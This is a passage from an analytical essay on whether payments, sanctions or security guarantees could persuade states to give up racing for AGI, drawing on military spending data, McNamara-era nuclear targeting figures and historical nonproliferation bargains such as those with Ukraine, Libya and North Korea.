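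If the leader stops too, both problems shrink. The recipient is safer, and the leader's lead does not grow, so the recipient's threat to resume still gives the payer a reason to keep paying. However, the threat is credible only if the recipient keeps its researchers and data centres, which would also help it cheat. Stafford and Trager find that sharing can sometimes work even when the leader cannot detect secret research, for instance if the breakthrough is probably many periods away, but that example does not apply if AGI is close.

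The payers could instead deposit the money with a neutral institution that paid the recipient each year. At 3% interest, a permanent payment of 11% of the recipient's national income would require a deposit of about 3.7 years of that income. Permanently doubling the recipient's income would require about 33 years of it. The institution would also have to resist pressure from the payers, and few could resist a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

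### Matching offers to goals

The table sorts the main things that states could offer by the goal they serve and by how easily the giver could withdraw them.

| Offer | What it mainly supplies | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash payments | Wealth | Yes |
| Shares in AI companies | Wealth that grows with AI | Only by freezing or seizing them |
| Online access to AI systems | Wealth | Yes, at once |
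| AI chips | Wealth and the means to resume racing | Not easily |
| Medicines and the knowledge to make them | Longer lives | Not once the recipient can make them |
| Tools for cyber-defence and detecting epidemics | Security against some threats | Partly, by ending updates |
| Verified restraint by rivals | Security against the main threat | Yes, by resuming development |

Most of the options that Dennis and colleagues discuss in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* supply wealth or the means to create it. They also mention AI for defending computer networks and spotting dangerous outbreaks, and note that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions. Such tools make a country safer, but not from a rival with AGI. Their suggestion closest to the offer considered in this section is that a dominant United States might share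 benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would be safe. They expect this to be harder than sharing with friends, for both political and security reasons.

They also doubt that promises to share benefits would be kept. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. A country that planned around shared benefits could end up worse off if the giver withdrew them. Sharing technology could also encourage a lagging state to race by bringing it closer to the leader. This fits Stafford and Trager's finding that a state just behind the leader may refuse a deal.

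*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) covers countries that current AI development may leave out, most of them outside the rich world. Wealth and access suit those countries well, since a given sum does the most good there. But few of them could build AGI soon, so compensating them would do little to slow the race. The states whose restraint matters most are richer or more heavily armed, and money motivates them less.

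AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence until 2040. It would make all AI research public, let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and establish "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests each side could destroy the other's computing capacity if the other broke the deal. Open research would give a lagging state technology, and with it much of the wealth it would otherwise race for. It would also keep that state's threat to resume racing credible. But states that have nearly caught up may be the most tempted to race, so the plan relies on the threat of destruction to deter them. A government that doubted this threat would be less safe under this plan than under one that kept the research secret.

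The draft treaties give more weight to security. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* makes stability depend on the parties' ability to verify one another's compliance, and seeks to preserve access to AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with transparency and confidence-building and progresses to full restrictions. It would pressure states outside the agreement through diplomacy, economic sanctions and export controls on AI chips.

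Sanctions have an advantage over payments when returns diminish. At γ = 2, halving a state's income lowers its utility from 6 to 5, as much as limitless wealth would raise it. If sanctions halved the state's income unless its AGI project made it limitlessly rich, the gamble's score would fall from 6.175 to 5.7, and a state with 85% survival without AGI would now accept 3.4 times its present income to forgo AGI. But if sanctions took only 30% of its income, no payment would be enough, and few sanctions have done even that much damage to a large economy. Sanctions can also backfire, as the oil embargo on Japan did, if the target thinks that giving in would leave it defenceless.

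*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much a state would improve its chance of winning the race by breaking it first. Money doesn't affect that chance, but controls on computer chips might. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a system in which the signatories jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Without such a system, it predicts that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. With one, a state's safety would no longer depend on its rival's promises. In the two-good example, if the keys raised the chance of survival without AGI from 85% to 90%, a state that no sum could persuade before would have a price again, although that price would be 6.2 times its national income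 every year.

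## What military budgets and nuclear arsenals reveal

Nobody has offered a government money to give up AGI, so we have no direct evidence of how much one would demand. But governments already give up some wealth for safety, and their military budgets show how much. Nuclear arsenals provide clearer evidence, because a state can estimate how many warheads it would need to ruin an enemy, and the size of its stockpile shows whether it built more than that.

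### What a budget can show

If a government follows Baldwin's marginal rule, its military budget shows how it values a little more safety against a little more wealth. How much a state loses by restraint depends instead on how quickly additional safety and wealth become less valuable as it gets more of them.

Suppose a state divides its income between arms, m, and everything else, c. Both follow the CRRA formula, with a coefficient of a for ordinary spending and b for arms. An extra dollar of ordinary spending is worth 1/cᵃ, and an extra dollar of arms is worth k/mᵇ, where k rises with the danger the state faces. Setting the two equal gives

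m = (k × cᵃ)^(1/b).

When c rises by 1%, m rises by about a/b per cent, so only the ratio of the two coefficients affects how the budget grows.

| Coefficient for ordinary spending (a) | Coefficient for arms (b) | Arms spending when ordinary spending doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Doubles |
| 3 | 3 | Doubles |
| 1 | 2 | Rises by 41% |
| 2 | 1 | Quadruples |

The states in the first two rows could have identical budgets for decades. But if safety were not at stake, the first would not sell a 10% chance of limitless wealth for any finite sum, while the second would sell it for about 5% of its national income a year.

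Changes in danger make budgets even harder to interpret. For the state in the third row, arms lose their value faster than other goods, so the military share of its income would fall if it grew richer and nothing else changed. But a richer country has more to protect, and its neighbours may be growing too. If k doubled whenever income doubled, arms spending would also double and the share would stay the same. Someone who looked only at income and spending would wrongly conclude that arms lose their value no faster than other goods.

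Nor can a budget separate Wolfers's point about arms from Baldwin's about safety, because the coefficient b combines the two.

### How spending responds to danger

Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, tried to separate the effect of danger on military spending from the effect of income. They used a statistical model of pairs of countries to predict each country's chance of entering a fatal military dispute. They then compared these predictions with the military spending of 165 countries between 1950 and 2000, controlling for national output, democracy, actual fighting and the spending of rivals and friends. Predicted risk is more useful here than a record of wars, because a strong army may have prevented a war that would otherwise have occurred.

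A rise of one percentage point in the predicted risk of a fatal dispute led to a 3% rise in military spending. For a country that spends 2.5% of its GDP on defence, that is less than 0.1% of GDP. So governments respond to ordinary changes in danger, but only slightly. However, a fatal dispute can be a border skirmish, so this is weak evidence of how much a government would spend to avoid losing its country.

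A state can pay far less for a little more safety in an ordinary year than it would pay to keep its independence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (2026) that Ukraine spent 3.7% of GDP on its military in 2016 and 40% in 2025. Some of the money was foreign, since Ukraine's partners gave or lent its government $52.2 billion in 2025. But even without that help, no peacetime budget would have revealed how much Ukraine was prepared to give up to stay independent.

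The table gives SIPRI's figures for several countries. Those for China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine are estimates.

| Country | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 | Rise in spending after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% | 11% |
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% | 62% |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% | 96% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% | 118% |
| India | 2.5% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.2% | 6.5% | 12% |
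| Japan | 0.9% | 1.4% | 61% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% | 207% |
| Switzerland | 0.7% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% | 1,501% |
| World | 2.2% | 2.5% | 41% |

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, after eleven years of growth, and its share of GDP was the highest since 2009. The rise followed a long fall in military spending as a share of GDP. American spending dropped from about 6% of GDP in the mid-1980s to about 3% at the end of the 1990s, and Germany's stayed below 2% from 1991 until 2025. The shares fell as danger declined, even though incomes rose.

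European military spending rose by 14% in 2025 alone, to twice its 2016 level, far more than economic growth could explain. SIPRI links the increase mainly to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and to doubts about whether the United States would still defend its European allies. American protection had apparently been saving those allies money, which suggests that a trusted security guarantee can replace some of a state's own arms.

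In June 2025 NATO members promised to raise military and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go to the armed forces, up from an earlier target of 2%. The other 1.5% can pay for things like protecting infrastructure. SIPRI warns of "creative accounting" here, citing reports that Italy tried to count a bridge to Sicily. In 2025 only Poland and Latvia spent more than 3.5% on their armed forces. Governments have also tried to spare their taxpayers. Britain has cut foreign aid to pay for defence, and Germany has exempted most military spending from its borrowing limit.

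### Whether richer states stop at enough

China's military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, but its share of GDP was the same in 2025 as in 2016, so spending grew about 1% for every 1% of economic growth over that period. In India and Vietnam the figure was roughly 0.8%, judging by SIPRI's data. Their military spending rose by 39% and 49% respectively but fell slightly as a share of GDP. All three countries put some of their new wealth into defence instead of holding their military spending fixed.

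Comparing countries gives a similar picture. Germany and India both spend 2.3% of GDP on their armed forces, although income per person is about twenty times higher in Germany. Switzerland, which is richer than either, spends only 0.8%. But even if the Swiss have enough security, they spend more than twice the world average of $352 per person on it.

Part of this proportionality may come from how states budget. NATO sets its spending targets as shares of GDP, and from 1976 Japan kept its military budget to about 1% of national output. Under rules like these, spending rises with income whether or not the country is in more danger. Military costs also rise as a country grows richer, because soldiers' pay has to compete with civilian wages, so a state could spend more every year just to stay as safe as it was.

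Growth might also lead governments to arm for different reasons. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth*, a study of five great powers, examines ambition, fear and legitimacy as motives. Its case studies describe France as coping with Germany, and Germany as twice trying and failing to dominate Europe. Military spending can rise with income in both countries, but a frightened state would spend less if its neighbour disarmed, while an ambitious one might see an opportunity.

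Military budgets at least show how large these payments would be. The cheapest deals priced earlier require paying the recipient 5% to 11% of its national income. SIPRI's figures imply a Chinese economy of about $20 trillion. Paying China 5% of that would cost about $1 trillion a year, slightly more than the American military budget, and paying 11% would cost $2.2 trillion, three-quarters of world military spending. By comparison, it took a major war in Europe to persuade NATO's members to promise another 1.5% of GDP for their own armed forces, spread over ten years.

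### How many warheads are enough

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted to limit the country's nuclear arsenal to what it needed. His standard was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a Soviet surprise attack. In 1962 he told President Kennedy that it seemed reasonable to define this as killing a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry.

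The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reprints McNamara's calculations in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001). McNamara assumed one-megaton warheads aimed at cities to kill as many people as possible, and a population with little protection from fallout. The last column of the table is calculated from his death tolls.

| Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
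|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

McNamara drew attention to the step from 400 to 800 warheads, which adds about ten percentage points to the share of the population killed and only three to the share of industry destroyed. The attacker runs out of large cities, and after about 850 warheads the remaining targets are towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

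Industrial damage behaves like a utility function with a ceiling, since quadrupling the attack from 400 warheads to 1,600 adds only six points. Deaths grow more like a logarithm. Every doubling from 100 warheads to 1,600 adds between 8 and 11 points, so each extra warhead kills fewer people, but the total does not level off within the table. To justify stopping at 400, McNamara therefore had to assume that Soviet leaders who were not deterred by the prospect of losing a quarter of their people would not be deterred by the prospect of losing half.

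Later officials set a slightly lower standard. The State Department's *Editorial Note* cites Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in McNamara's department and put the standard at 20% to 25% of the population and half of industry. They wrote that McNamara had settled on this level as a matter of judgement, and that Congress and the White House had agreed to it. By their revised figures, even 200 delivered warheads would have met the standard, killing 21% of the population and destroying 72% of industry.

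*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, supports the view that more weapons would have added little. It reports government estimates that an all-out attack would kill 20% to 40% of the Soviet population if people stayed where they were. McNamara's table gives about the same range for 200 to 800 warheads, though the United States had thousands of long-range warheads by 1979. The comparison is rough because the 1979 estimates are for an attack on military and economic targets, not one designed to kill as many people as possible.

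The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, by the government's count, and the Soviet stockpile peaked at about 40,000 in 1986, by independent estimates. Many of these weapons were for battlefields, ships and air defence, so it would be misleading to compare the totals directly with the number needed to devastate an enemy's cities and industry. McNamara made a fairer comparison in a 1967 speech, *Mutual Deterrence*. He said that American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 would be enough to destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry.

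### Targeting the other side's weapons

Targeting cities cannot explain these numbers because, as Leitenberg (2026) points out, large cities don't move and the number worth attacking is more or less constant. The number of missiles to attack can grow because the enemy can build more. If each American warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a Soviet silo, one warhead for each of 1,000 silos leaves 300 missiles, two leave 90 and three leave 27. If the Soviet Union builds another 1,000 silos, the United States needs twice as many warheads to destroy the same share.

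A state would want to destroy an enemy's missiles to limit the damage to itself. Its returns increase as it destroys more of them, because the attacker's returns to additional warheads diminish. In McNamara's matching table for a Soviet attack on the United States, 800 ten-megaton warheads would kill 78% of Americans and 100 would kill 42%. So eliminating the first 700 warheads would save 36% of the population, while eliminating the last 100 would save another 42%. Someone who wants to survive a nuclear war therefore has little use for a defence unless it is nearly perfect.

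In a 1965 memorandum to President Johnson, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, McNamara examined what such protection would cost. The table gives the memorandum's estimates for a Soviet first strike in 1975. The costs cover ten years and are in addition to $16.8 billion for assured destruction.

| American protection | Added cost | American deaths |
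|---|---|---|
| Existing civil defence plans | $1.4 billion | 130–135 million |
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $3.6 billion | 110–115 million |
| Missile defences for 20 cities, with other measures | $28.1 billion | 80–95 million |
| Missile defences for 47 cities, with other measures | $35.7 billion | 50–80 million |

The memorandum argues that each addition to these defences is worth less than the last, but its own figures don't clearly show diminishing returns. Using the midpoint of each range, shelters save about 20 million people for another $2.2 billion, defending 20 cities saves another 25 million for $24.5 billion, and extending the defences to 47 cities saves over 20 million more for only $7.6 billion. The ranges are too wide for these comparisons to carry much weight.

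McNamara's better reason for rejecting the programme was that the Soviet Union could cancel much of the benefit for substantially less than the United States had spent. If it responded with more missiles and defences of its own, American deaths with 47 cities defended would rise to between 75 and 100 million, and the cost of assured destruction would rise from $16.8 billion to $28.5 billion. The United States declined because it could not get the protection it wanted, not because it already felt safe enough.

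If an AGI could find every hidden submarine or help shoot down nearly every missile, it would provide the most valuable gains in security, which no amount of money could buy in 1965. A government that appears content with its nuclear forces today might still want such a system very much.

### Insurance against losing the force

A state that wants only assured destruction may also need many more than 400 warheads, because some will not survive a surprise attack, some will fail, and defences will stop others. If a fraction f gets through, the state needs 400/f warheads, which is 500 if 80% get through and 4,000 if 10% do.

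According to the 1965 memorandum, buying enough extra missiles to insure against a fall to 20% of their expected effectiveness would cost fifteen times as much as insuring against a fall to 80%. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a Pentagon paper on McNamara's views, says planners should measure the force under the worst conditions they could reasonably imagine. This standard resembles the neorealist habit of preparing for what is possible instead of what is likely, and it can make almost any arsenal look inadequate. In the 1967 speech, McNamara conceded that the United States had built more than it needed because it had been unsure in 1961 what the Soviet Union would build.

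Stockpiles can therefore keep growing even if the goal behind them saturates. The state lacks confidence that its weapons would work. Better information might provide that confidence more cheaply than more warheads would, just as inspections might reassure a state that fears a rival's secret AGI project.

The weapons a state builds as insurance also threaten its rival. In a *Draft Memorandum* to Johnson in 1966, McNamara wrote that Soviet leaders seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans saw Soviet forces. Soviet leaders had some reason to, since *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* lists about 300 Soviet warheads in that year, against more than 6,000 American ones. Deployments in Cuba would have doubled the Soviet missile force. Historians disagree about whether their main purpose was to protect Cuba or to narrow this gap. If it was to narrow the gap,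 the Soviet Union accepted a serious risk of war because it did not consider 300 warheads enough.

The Americans then found a way to put several warheads on one missile. McNamara held the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, but the total number of warheads on American missiles would rise from about 1,400 in 1966 to over 4,000 by 1972. The extra warheads would help to overwhelm Soviet defences, and greater accuracy would make them more dangerous to Soviet silos. A limit on AI chips or data centres could fail in the same way if developers learned to get much more out of each one.

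### Status and domestic interests

Some of the nuclear buildup may have had little to do with safety. Soviet leaders wanted the United States to treat them as equals, and an arsenal of similar size was visible proof that they were. A state that cares about rank keeps valuing additional weapons as long as its rival has more. But equal cuts would not lower its rank, so it might accept a mutual limit without payment, even if it would refuse a large sum to limit its arsenal alone and fall behind.

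Status does not convincingly explain tens of thousands of warheads, though. Britain and France also see themselves as great powers, and each keeps only a few hundred. Status may better explain why a country wants nuclear weapons at all.

The evidence of domestic interests is clearer. For the five years from 1967, the American armed services asked for $50.5 billion for strategic forces, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. The Army wanted a missile defence system, and the Air Force wanted a new bomber and a new interceptor aircraft. Neither service had much reason to say that the country already had enough, even if its leaders sincerely believed in the weapons. Estimates of the enemy could also differ between organisations. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency had produced separate estimates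 behind the 1960 election's "missile gap", which turned out not to exist.

Politicians also found it hard to stop adding weapons. McNamara argued that the United States should rely on deterrence instead of missile defence. But according to the State Department's history of the debate, defending only 25 cities would have been politically indefensible, while a thin system would have annoyed both supporters and opponents of missile defence. In his 1967 speech, McNamara explained why more weapons would achieve so little, then announced a thin system anyway, officially to protect against China.

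If domestic interests were the main reason the arsenals grew so large, their size is poor evidence that states as a whole always want more security, though it is quite good evidence that a government may keep building after its own analysts have said it has enough. AI laboratories, armed forces and suppliers could put similar pressure on a government considering an offer to stop.

The end of the Cold War gives some indication of which causes mattered most. Independent estimates put the world total at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it at 12,187 in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles. The nuclear powers had become much richer by then, so a lack of money cannot explain the whole fall, though it certainly mattered in Russia during the 1990s. A less intense rivalry explains more of it. The United States and Russia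 each still have roughly 4,000 warheads in their stockpiles, about ten times the number McNamara wanted to be able to deliver.

### China's small force

China tested its first bomb in 1964 and then, unlike the superpowers, kept its arsenal small for decades. It had perhaps 200 to 300 warheads, and as late as the 1990s only about 20 of its missiles could reach the mainland United States. Poverty might explain the small arsenal at first, but the number of warheads changed little between 1980 and 2015, while China's economy grew more than twentyfold. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), trace the restraint largely to the beliefs of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, who thought that a few weapons able to survive an attack were enough to deter one.

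China is the best example of a state that decided it had enough of one kind of security, nuclear warheads. But its total military budget kept rising in step with its income, and the money went into ships, aircraft and conventional missiles, so a government can have all the warheads it wants and still want to be stronger.

That restraint has since ended, with SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rising from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 now. SIPRI says the arsenal is growing faster than any other country's (Defence Industry Europe, *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, 2026). By January 2026, China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields in its north.

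China has not explained the change, and several of the motives that drove the superpowers could apply. American missile defences and more accurate weapons may have convinced Chinese leaders that a small force might not survive. If so, their goal is the same as before but requires more warheads. They may instead want to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan, or to have an arsenal that matches China's new standing in the world. If China is worried about its force surviving, a bargain would be possible, because limits on American defences and first-strike weapons would reduce the number of warheads it needs. If it wants freedom to act against Taiwan, the same limits would strengthen its position without giving it a reason to stop adding warheads.

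If the first explanation is right, 200 warheads satisfied China for forty years because its leaders expected the weapons to survive an attack. If AGI cast doubt on whether a state's weapons would survive, it could likewise revive a demand that had seemed settled for decades. American officials may now be reconsidering how many weapons they need, too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and advocates of a larger American arsenal cite China's new missiles as the reason to build one.

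## What states have accepted or refused in exchange for security

Foreign powers have often asked governments to give up nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, in return for money, protection or relief from a threat. These offers are the closest historical parallel to offering a state something in return for giving up AGI. The table compares seven of them. The shares of national income are rough because estimates of the size of several of these economies vary widely.

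| State | What it could give up | Money | Security | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | Weapons inherited from the Soviet Union | Fuel, debt relief and aid worth almost 5% of a year's income | Assurances, but no duty to defend it | Gave up the weapons by 1996; Russia attacked in 2014 and 2022 |
| Libya, 2003 | An early nuclear programme and chemical weapons | An end to sanctions | An informal promise not to overthrow the regime | Disarmed; NATO helped rebels overthrow the regime in 2011 |
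| South Korea, 1970s | A plan to make plutonium | Reactor loans it stood to lose | An alliance it stood to lose | Stopped; the alliance has lasted |
| Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | Secret plutonium research | Trade and reactor fuel it stood to lose | Informal American protection it stood to lose | Stopped twice; American support has continued |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production | Two reactors worth about a fifth of a year's income, and oil | A promised assurance against nuclear attack | Froze its plutonium work but secretly pursued uranium; the deal collapsed in 2002 |
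| Iraq, 1990s | Its remaining weapons programmes | Oil exports worth 20% to 40% of yearly income | None | Destroyed its weapons but did not prove it; the United States invaded in 2003 |
| Iran, 2015 | Most of its uranium enrichment | Usable frozen funds worth about an eighth of a year's income, and oil sales | None | Complied until 2019; the United States had left in 2018 |

Unlike AGI, a nuclear weapon makes nobody richer. Stafford and Trager point out that a nearly finished bomb is worth very little, whereas AI research brings economic benefits long before a final breakthrough. A state that stops building a bomb saves money, but one that stops developing AI loses income as well as possible protection. These cases are therefore better evidence of what states want in exchange for security than of what they would want in exchange for wealth, and an offer that persuaded a state to give up a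 bomb would probably be too small to persuade it to give up AGI.

### Ukraine's price

Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. According to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), Ukraine's government wanted protection for its borders, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help paying to dismantle the missiles, and a say in how that was done. It got most of this from the United States and Russia in January 1994.

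Russia agreed to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel containing as much uranium as Ukraine's long-range warheads. It also wrote off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt to pay for the smaller warheads it had removed in 1992. Brooks values the fuel at about $1 billion and American pledges of aid at over $900 million. The package was therefore worth about $2.4 billion, or a little under 5% of Ukraine's national income in 1994, spread over several years. The cheapest AGI deals priced earlier would cost at least that share of income every year.

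Ukraine gained even less than this suggests, because the fuel replaced uranium it was handing over and some of the American money paid for destroying missiles and silos.

One reason Ukraine accepted so little in return is that the weapons were worth less to it than their number suggests. Ukrainian troops guarded them, but American officials understood that a missile launch needed orders from both the Russian and the Ukrainian presidents. Russia had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage. Many of the missiles were near the end of their service life, and Ukraine would have lost Western aid and trade if it had kept the weapons, while its economy was collapsing.

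American eagerness may have led Ukraine to ask for more. Pifer thinks that by talking about little except nuclear weapons for two years, Washington may have convinced some Ukrainians that the weapons were a more valuable bargaining chip. Russia would not admit publicly that it was compensating Ukraine for the smaller warheads, because other former Soviet republics might have asked for the same. President Boris Yeltsin instead made the promise in a private letter. A group of states that compensated one country for giving up AGI would face similar claims from others.

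Ukraine and Russia exchanged warheads for fuel in stages, so neither had to trust the other very much. In the first ten months, Russia was to deliver 100 tons of fuel and Ukraine at least 200 warheads. Ukrainian experts could watch the Russians take the warheads apart. This part of the bargain worked, and the last warhead had left Ukraine by June 1996.

Ukraine asked for a treaty with security guarantees, and the United States refused. Instead, in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to consult if anyone questioned the promise. American officials deliberately gave the document no legal force and mostly repeated commitments they had already made to other countries. They also insisted on the word "assurance" because "guarantee" suggested the kind of protection that NATO members have. Ukrainian and Russian use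 a single word for both, so the Americans stated for the record that the word meant only "assurance".

Ukraine could not take its nuclear weapons back if the other parties broke their promises. Its acceptance of the deal also doesn't show that it valued money above safety, because the weapons offered uncertain protection and friendship with the West seemed to offer some protection too.

### Libya's bargain

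Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, but was still years away from a nuclear weapon.

In return for disarming, Libya got foreign investment in its oil industry and normal relations with the West, but nobody paid it a large sum. Earlier that year, Libya had itself agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion, about a tenth of its yearly national income, to the families of people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. That payment was not part of the weapons deal, but both were steps towards ending sanctions.

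It is hard to know how far Libya disarmed for the benefits it was offered and how far it did so out of fear. President George W. Bush's administration credited the invasion of Iraq, which had begun nine months before Libya's announcement. Flynt Leverett, who had worked on Bush's National Security Council, argued in 2004 that Libya had been negotiating for years and wanted a clear agreement that sanctions would end if it disarmed. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock concluded in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005) that diplomacy and the threat of force had worked together. They thought it important that the United States and Britain had offered to change their policy towards Muammar Gaddafi instead of trying to remove him.

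If Gaddafi thought the weapons programme was more likely to bring an invasion than to prevent one, he needed no compensation for giving it up. In that case, he was like the state in the earlier example that would give something up to avoid AGI because pursuing it made the state less safe, and Libya would be poor evidence that a government will trade away a capability it believes it needs.

### Allies with something to lose

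South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing about 20,000 of its troops and President Park Chung Hee doubted that the rest would stay. In 1975 it signed a contract for a French plant that could have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to withhold a loan for a power reactor and warned that the whole relationship was at risk. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976. Some research continued, and interest revived when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw more troops, but it faded after Carter dropped the plan and Ronald Reagan reaffirmed the alliance.

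Taiwan had a similar reason to want a bomb after China tested one in 1964. It stopped its plutonium work under American pressure in the late 1970s, although the United States was about to end its defence treaty with the island. Taiwan later resumed the work in secret. In 1988 a senior nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, fled to the United States with evidence, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. Taiwan had no formal guarantee by then, but it still depended on American weapons and reactor fuel, and in the mid-1980s its sales to the United States were worth almost a quarter of its national income.

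In both cases, building a bomb would have endangered the protection the government already had. Neither government sold its programme for cash. Their restraint supports offering protection more than offering money, but it came mostly from the threat of losing an ally, and nobody could threaten the United States or China in the same way over AGI.

Statistical studies link protection to less nuclear proliferation. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. However, patrons do not assign guarantees at random, and they may prefer to protect countries they already trust not to build a bomb.

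Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found, using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, that American sanctions since the late 1970s had rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way, but had deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. The countries that still pursued a bomb were mostly isolated and had little to lose. Famous cases such as North Korea, Iraq and Iran therefore make economic pressure look less effective than it is, because they leave out the countries that were deterred from starting a programme.

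If AGI followed the same pattern, offers and threats would work best on countries that had not yet built a large AI industry, and less well on the United States and China, which already have.

National wealth also seems to matter. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that, as they grew richer, poor countries became more likely to seek nuclear weapons and rich countries became less likely to. The increase among poor countries probably reflects what they could afford. The decrease among rich countries is consistent with governments having less to gain from a dangerous project when their citizens are comfortable. But few countries have ever sought the bomb, so a handful of cases could change the result.

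These studies measure alliances, trade and sanctions, not cash offers, so we cannot use them to estimate how much restraint a given payment would buy. Stafford and Trager's evidence on sharing technology is more encouraging. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build a bomb but only nine have done so, and Stafford and Trager think civilian help was important in persuading Egypt and Ukraine. They acknowledge that people dispute whether the same help has spread weapons technology. This problem would be worse with AI, because nobody has yet found a clear line between AI that is safe to share and AI that helps a country resume the race.

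### Bargains that broke down

North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium production facilities. Under the Agreed Framework, its deal with the United States, it would receive two power reactors costing over $4 billion, about a fifth of its annual national income by South Korean estimates. Until they were ready, it would receive 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year, worth less than half a per cent of its income. The United States also promised a formal assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

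The freeze lasted eight years, but in 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The United States responded by stopping its oil shipments. North Korea expelled inspectors and, in 2006, tested its first bomb. Critics of the deal think North Korea never meant to give up nuclear weapons. Its defenders say that the reactors were years late and that Washington was slow to improve relations. The defenders are right about the delays, which gave North Korea a reason to keep a second route to a bomb, but the critics could also be right about its intentions.

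According to The Cipher Brief's *Security Assurances and Lasting Peace in Ukraine*, North Korea's chief negotiator in the next round of talks, Kim Gye Gwan, insisted on security assurances before the joint statement of September 2005. The United States gave them, declaring that it had no intention of attacking or invading. That month it also acted against a bank in Macau, which froze about $25 million of North Korean money, and North Korea stayed away from the talks for over a year. The sum was around a thousandth of North Korea's national income, so its leaders were presumably worried about access to banks, or about whether the United States meant what it had signed.

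Iraq appears to have turned down a much larger sum. The United Nations banned its oil exports in 1990. The ban was supposed to end once inspectors confirmed that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Oil exports had earned Iraq about $15 billion a year, so it lost roughly $90 billion, less whatever it made by smuggling, over the six years before limited sales resumed.

But American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein had obstructed the inspectors partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. On this reading, he gave up perhaps a third of the country's income for the appearance of a deterrent. He also had reason to doubt that proving he had disarmed would end the sanctions. President George H. W. Bush had said in 1991 that they should stay while Saddam remained in power, and Secretary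 of State Madeleine Albright said something similar in 1997. If Saddam believed them, he had no offer of relief that he could expect to be honored, and so none to refuse. Ordinary Iraqis also suffered most of the loss, so the national figure is a poor measure of how much the sanctions hurt him.

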